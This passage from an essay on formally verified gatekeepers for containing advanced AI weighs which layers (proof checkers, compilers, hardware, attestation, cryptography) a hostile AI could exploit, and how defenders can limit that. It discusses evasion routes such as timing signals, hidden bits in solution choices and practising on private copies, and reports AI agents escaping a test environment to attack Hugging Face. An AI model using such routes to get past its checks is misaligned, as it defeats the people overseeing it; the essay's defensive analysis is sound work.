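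The code that checks signatures is part of the trusted computing base, so the builders would have to verify the new code, reproduce the new build and publish a new approved value of *R*. They would also have to allow for longer signatures. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, while signatures in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, are between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes.

ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody has proved those problems hard either. Another NIST standard, SLH-DSA, depends only on hash functions for its security. Measured boot already needs a sound hash function, so a gatekeeper that used SLH-DSA for its module and rules could drop one mathematical assumption without adding another. SLH-DSA signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long and slow to produce, but this hardly matters for rules that people sign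 a few times a year. The chip's manufacturer, however, chooses the signature method for the attestation report.

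## Whether a superintelligent adversary could use these gaps

People learned of the December 2026 weaknesses because the companies that found them told the US government, but an AI trying to defeat a gatekeeper would have no reason to report a flaw it found. The harm it could do with that flaw would depend largely on which parts of the gatekeeper it could reach.

### The cases side by side

The table below lists one case for each layer and two for the proof checker. "Outside" means no proof covered the flawed part.

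| Layer and case | What the adversary must control | Inside or outside the proved part | Who found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim: Verdi read one command as two | The text of a command | Outside | Fonseca and colleagues | They reported it to the developers |
| Proof checker: Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture | A submitted proof | Outside | Kumar, with AI assistance | The proof kernel now checks the part it had skipped |
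| Proof checker: BCF accepted forged certificates | A certificate | Outside | Cai and colleagues | Keel, a verified replacement |
| Compiler: CompCert mistranslated a comparison | The program to be compiled | Outside | Yang and colleagues | The developers verified more of the front end |
| Runtime: Lean reserved too little memory | A number that the program passes on unchecked | Outside | Gopinathan, with a Claude agent | One of Lean's developers wrote a fix |
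| Operating-system kernel: xv6 could run an old program's instructions | An earlier program on the same machine | Inside, before the proof was complete | Kaashoek and Zeldovich, with AI agents | One extra instruction |
| Processor: Spectre and Meltdown leaked secrets | A program on the same processor | Outside | Security researchers | Patches for particular leaks |
| Memory: GPUThor flipped bits despite ECC | A program on the graphics card | Outside | Lin and colleagues | No complete fix without new hardware |
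| Build: the XZ backdoor | The release package | Outside | Freund | Debian rebuilt its build machines |
| Attestation: TEE.fail extracted a signing key | The server's hardware and operating-system kernel | Outside | Chuang and colleagues | None planned |
| Cryptography: the December 2026 weaknesses | Not disclosed | Outside | OpenAI and Anthropic, with unreleased models | A move to post-quantum standards |

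Ten of the eleven flaws lay outside anything that people had proved. The other was in xv6 code that researchers were still verifying, and they repaired it before they finished. This is evidence for verification, but the list is biased. Everyone in the "who found it" column wanted the flaw repaired and published or reported it, so the list could not include a flaw that somebody found and kept secret.

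An AI that can submit only actions and certificates could have tried to use about four of these flaws: the two in proof checkers, the one in the shim and perhaps the one in the runtime. To use the flaws in processors, memory and xv6, it would normally need to run a program on the gatekeeper's machine. To use the others, it would need a person at the server, some control over the build, or a mathematical discovery and somewhere to send a forged signature. The builders therefore decide much of what the adversary can reach. If they let the AI write their build scripts or share their processor, it could try to use several more of the flaws in the table.

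### One exploit against every possible case

Security engineers often complain that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, put this complaint into logic. Let Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) mean that program *P*, given input *x*, breaks its specification within *s* steps. Anyone can test one such claim by running *P* for *s* steps. The attacker wants

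∃*x* ∃*s* Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*),

which says that some input eventually breaks *P*. The defender wants

∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*),

which says that no input ever does. Logicians call the attacker's kind of statement Σ₁ ("sigma-one") and the defender's Π₁ ("pi-one"). One working exploit proves the attacker right. A million failed attacks do not prove the defender right, because the next one may succeed. Moon and Varshney mention a recent example called Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that had been there for nearly ten years before anybody disclosed it.

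Kang and Kim also prove that choosing attacks more cleverly does not remove the difference. A tester that uses AI to choose a limited number of attacks on each program, and reports "no exploit" if they all fail, will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could give it a list of those exceptions, and the corrected tester would sort every program into safe and unsafe without error. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do that for programs in general.

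The theorem gives no error rate. A tester could be wrong about infinitely many programs and still be right about almost every program that people write, so testing a gatekeeper remains worthwhile. The theorem also applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so in principle the defender could check them all. But even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), so in practice the defender can test only a tiny fraction.

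The way out is a proof that covers every case at once, usually by means of an invariant. Kang and Kim accept this, but point out that the proof protects the real system only under four conditions that it does not establish:

- The verifier accepts only valid proofs.
- The theory in which people write the proofs is consistent.
- The definitions mean what people intended, including the definition of a violation.
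- The model matches the system that people actually deploy. Kang and Kim call the link between the two the schema.

They say a safety proof moves the risk to these four places. Consistency is the least worrying of them, because logicians have long used the standard theories without finding a contradiction. If a theory is consistent, then any statement it proves of the form "no input ever breaks *P*" is true. Suppose the theory proves this, but some input breaks *P* after 1,000 steps. Running *P* on that input for 1,000 steps is a finite calculation, which the theory can reproduce line by line. The theory would therefore also prove that *P* is unsafe, and so contradict itself.

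Of the eleven flaws in the table, two were in verifiers, most of the rest were mismatches between a model and a real system, and none was a contradiction in a theory. Kang and Kim explain that mismatches are the hardest to rule out because people can share a verifier, a theory and a set of definitions across many proofs, but each new installation has to match its own model, and an adversary can probe each installation for mismatches. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment and attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. Kang and Kim argue that even a valid proof would not have prevented this breach, because one component could do more than its builders had assumed.

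### Blind search and the physics of a chip

A process without intelligence can find a mismatch between a design and a physical machine. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, showed this with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection. The algorithm had to produce a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. The circuit had no clock, and its parts reacted in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times too fast for the job.

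The algorithm chose the 1,800 bits that controlled 100 cells in one corner of a configurable chip. It began with 50 random configurations and loaded each onto the real chip. Each configuration's score depended on how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The algorithm then produced 50 new configurations, mostly by mixing and slightly altering the better ones, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. The final circuit told the tones apart perfectly.

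Thompson held cells at fixed values to see which ones affected the circuit's behaviour, and only 32 did. Several of these had no wired path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they should have had no effect, but the circuit worked less well without them. Thompson suggested that they influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily because they had become radios, which amplified signals from nearby computers and used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on another workbench.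 The oscillators did not work in simulations that included the stray electrical effects the researchers expected.

Bird and Layzell conclude that unrestricted search on real hardware may exploit any physical property that affects the circuit. This supports the critics, since a superintelligent designer should be able to find such effects at least as well as blind variation can. It is weaker evidence that an AI could exploit them from behind a gatekeeper, because the search had two advantages that the AI would lack.

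Thompson's search controlled the chip's settings directly, while an adversary who submits a certificate only supplies data to a fixed program. The search also got a detailed score for each of the about 250,000 settings it tried. Thompson's earlier experiments recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed because small improvements didn't change the score. A gatekeeper that answers only "accepted" or "rejected" gives an equally poor signal. It should also answer after a fixed time, because otherwise its response time could act as a score.

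The results were also fragile. Replacing the transistors in one of Layzell's oscillators with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%. A trick that an AI had practised on its own machine might therefore fail on the gatekeeper's. But an intelligent adversary could replace many of the trials with calculation, and nobody knows how many it would still need.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem shows

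Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems) to argue that proof is the only reliable protection. The theorem is that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. No AI, however intelligent, can violate a property that has a proof.

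The completeness theorem is not enough for the first half of this argument. If a safety statement has no proof, the theorem implies only that the statement is false in some system that fits the axioms. Axioms for arithmetic also fit number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. The safety violation might happen only after such a "number" of steps, which no real machine could take. So a program can be safe and still have no safety proof in a given theory.

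The argument holds once we assume finitely many states. For example, a toy gatekeeper might have two bits of memory. The first bit is 1 if the check has passed, and the second is 1 if the action has been released. The machine starts at 00. Passing the check changes 00 to 10, releasing the action changes 10 to 11, and a reset changes 11 back to 00. The forbidden state is 01, in which the action has been released but the check has not passed. Following every possible move from 00 leads only to 10, 11 and back to 00. This list of moves proves that the machine never reaches 01, because any route there would have appeared in it.

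For any finite machine, either a safety proof exists or a violation does. But nobody may be able to find the proof, because the full list would be impossibly long for a real computer. The argument therefore does not show that every system without a known proof is unsafe. Omohundro makes a more modest claim elsewhere, that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. The record of bugs in unverified software supports this.

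The other half of the argument, that nobody can violate a proved property, holds for the model. In the toy gatekeeper, no sequence of moves on the list leads to 01. But if the memory chip flips the second bit, 00 becomes 01. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the moves on the list, and the bit flip is not one of them.

A proof about the model shows that Beh(*model*) ⊆ Σ, meaning that everything the model can do is acceptable. To conclude anything about the machine, people also need the premise

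Beh(*machine*) ⊆ Beh(*model*),

which says that the machine does only what the model allows. This looks like the theorem about CompCert, but it is a claim about a physical object. Measurements can support it, and a theory of physics can help to explain it, but no derivation can establish it by itself. It was false for seL4's model when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, and Rowhammer makes it false for any model in which memory always keeps its contents.

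Tegmark and Omohundro know they need this premise. They write that the security of their whole scheme rests on the hardware that checks the proofs, and their list of unsolved problems includes working out how far a physical device can depart from the computation used to describe it. In the meantime, they hope for designs that are provably safe against "specified levels of attack". Such a proof would be valuable, but it would cover only the specified attacks.

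They are right that no AI "can do what is provably impossible" if "impossible" means impossible in the model. But an AI might still be able to make the hardware behave in a way that the model leaves out.

### Why undecidability does not rule out a gatekeeper

Another objection is that containment is impossible even in theory. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases this objection on the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

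The proof supposes that there is a perfect harm detector, which can determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any program *T* that does nothing harmful itself, we can build a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops, so the detector could be used to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no perfect harm detector.

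The proof is correct, but it only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that starts at 10 and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 will stop, and this is easy to prove. Kang and Kim make the same point about safety, and the proofs about Keel, Candle and xv6 are examples of proofs about particular programs.

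A gatekeeper also does an easier job than the one Alfonseca and colleagues describe. They call a machine containable only if some strategy stops its harmful actions and allows all the others. A gatekeeper is allowed to block a harmless action if the AI has failed to prove it safe. It also only has to check a finished proof, which takes a limited number of steps, rather than predict what the AI will do.

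Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the whole world as its input. But the proof is needed for the gatekeeper, which its builders can restrict as much as they like.

Their objection is stronger as a point about usefulness. They want superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Few proposals for reducing poverty could come with a proof of safety, so a gatekeeper would block most of them. A grid operator would lose much less by using a gatekeeper, because the limits on a power line are easy to state.

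### The argument over models of the world

Most of the public dispute about verified AI safety is about whether the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Checking this would take thorough and continual inspection.

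Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and working out directly how serious they are.

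Omohundro replied that critics such as Hatfield-Dodds have the argument backwards. He argued that security is hard even with formal verification, but that a powerful AI will probably find and use whatever flaws remain in a system without a proof. He also argued that proofs about the software are enough if the AI can attack only through the digital channels its designers gave it. If it can attack physically, people need a model of the device and a proof against a stated class of attackers, which goes beyond today's usual practice.

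Nora Ammann, who later became director of ARIA's programme, answered that a model can be deliberately cautious instead of exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof that the system is safe at every temperature below 50 applies to the real system. A monitor can compare the model with new measurements and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. Ammann also pointed out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can examine them.

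Ammann's reply is a good one for hardware that fails at random. Suppose three machines check each certificate and two must accept it. The builders could use a model in which any one machine may do anything during a check. If they prove that no unsafe action gets out under this model, the proof would hold whatever made the machine fail, whether a bit flip, a faulty processor core or an undiscovered physical effect. They would still have to trust the part that counts the votes, and to assume that two machines never wrongly accept the same certificate. That assumption is reasonable for random faults, but not for a soundness bug that all three machines share.

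Omohundro's distinction between digital and physical attacks also helps, though the boundary is less clear than it sounds. Researchers have caused bit flips just by sending data to a device. Nobody has done this with a certificate, but a proof about the software would not rule it out.

Ammann intends the method for AI systems that might manipulate people, copy themselves onto other computers or do research on their own, but could not discover and exploit new principles of physics just by computing. Ammann does not claim it would work against an AI that could, which is the critics' most extreme case. This makes the disagreement smaller than it looks, since Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verifying software and object mainly to guarantees about the physical world.

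### What favours the defenders

An AI has much less opportunity to manipulate a gatekeeper than to manipulate a person at a text terminal. The certificate is a file in a fixed format, and emotional appeals have no effect on the program that reads it. The AI might still persuade the operators to switch the gatekeeper off, but they do not need to talk to the AI.

The builders can also limit what the AI sends out. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only submit that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If eight solutions were acceptable, it could hide a three-bit message in its choice. Few practical problems have a single solution, but a specification can often create one, for example by demanding the cheapest safe plan and adding a rule for breaking ties.

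Failed attempts leave evidence, because the gatekeeper can store every certificate. After developers fix a soundness bug, operators can recheck every old certificate with the fixed version to find out whether the AI ever used the bug. This would not undo an action the gatekeeper had already let through, and a careful AI would practise on a private copy first. But it would still risk exposure each time it used the flaw on the real machine, and it could not be sure that the copy matched it.

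Repairs also accumulate, because developers who fix a flaw can add a test that stops it from coming back. AI now helps defenders do this faster. It helped find the three soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in August and the flaw that Trail of Bits reported in September, which had affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Searching for flaws still leaves the defenders with the harder task. Suppose a checker has five flaws, and the defenders' AI finds each of them with a probability of 90%. It finds all five with a probability of only 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the attacker's AI is equally good and searches independently, the probability that it finds at least one flaw that the defenders missed is

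1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 38%.

A second, independent search by the defenders would reduce this to about 4%, but the searches may not be independent. An AI used for both searches may miss the same flaw twice, and a more intelligent adversary may notice a kind of flaw that the defenders' AI never finds.

The defenders may also be unable to trust the AI they use to search for flaws. If an AI they suspect of being hostile examines the checker and reports no flaws, that report is very weak evidence that the checker is sound, because the AI might have found a flaw and kept quiet. If the same AI supplies a proof that the checker is sound, people can verify the proof without trusting the AI. They need a trustworthy verifier, but it can be a different, slower program that the AI has had no chance to study. This is the strongest reason to ask untrusted AI for proofs as well as bug reports.

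### Adding up the risks

A gatekeeper can fail if any one of its layers fails. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that each layer has a flaw the adversary can use, then

P(*at least one usable flaw*) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ.

This is the union bound. It holds whether or not the flaws are related, so people can use it without knowing how a weak compiler affects the chance of a weak checker.

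The probability that a gatekeeper contains a usable flaw is at most the sum of the probabilities for the seven layers of its trusted computing base. In a purely illustrative case, the probability is 0.5% each for the proof checker, the shim, and the attestation and its keys; 0.2% for the compiler and runtime; and 0.1% each for the operating-system kernel, the processor and memory, and the build and delivery. The sum is 2%. The exact figure is 1.98% if the layers are independent, and it could be as low as 0.5% if the flaws always occur together.

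Work is most useful on the layers that contribute most to the sum. A perfect compiler and runtime would lower the bound only from 2% to 1.8%, while halving the risk in the checker, the shim and the keys would lower it to 1.25%. Dickson's point about Mars missions therefore matters to gatekeeper builders, who can easily spend years perfecting one layer while most of the risk is in the others.

Estimating these probabilities from measured failure rates can give badly wrong results when an adversary is searching for failures. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad certificate in a trillion, someone testing a thousand random bad certificates every second would wait about 30 years, on average, to see it fail. An AI that read the checker's source and worked out which bad certificate the checker would accept would need only one attempt, because the failure rate on that certificate is 1, even though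 the average is 10⁻¹².

The sum should therefore use the probability that such a certificate exists and that the AI can find it. Lean's proof kernel had checked an enormous amount of mathematics written in good faith before July 2026, and a failure rate calculated from that record would have been close to zero. But the bug behind the Collatz disproof was present until version 4.32.2 fixed it on 28 July, so in hindsight the probability that a usable flaw existed was 100%.

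Multiplying average rates for two checkers can mislead in the same way, because a single proof can exploit a flaw in each, as Kumar's proof did.

A superintelligent adversary would also raise several of the probabilities at once, because the skills that help it to find a flaw in a compiler would help it with the shim and the operating-system kernel too. If each of the seven layers had a 10% chance of containing a flaw that it could use, the union bound would be 70%. Even if the layers were independent, the probability of at least one usable flaw would be

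1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

Nobody can measure the 10%, because it depends on an adversary that does not exist yet. The calculation can only show how reliable each layer would have to be. To keep the total below 1% with seven equally reliable layers, each layer's probability of failure would have to be below about 0.14%. Ordinary testing could not establish that against an opponent more capable than the testers.

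Average rates are still the right measure for failures the AI cannot influence, such as a cosmic ray hitting a memory chip. Builders can therefore make the sum more reliable by turning failures that an adversary can choose into failures that only chance can cause. A verified checker does this for the certificate, because the AI can no longer cause a wrong verdict just by finding an input the programmer overlooked. It would have to find a mistake in the proof's assumptions and a way to exploit it through the certificate. A separate machine, a fixed response time and a limit on the work each certificate can require make such an attack harder.
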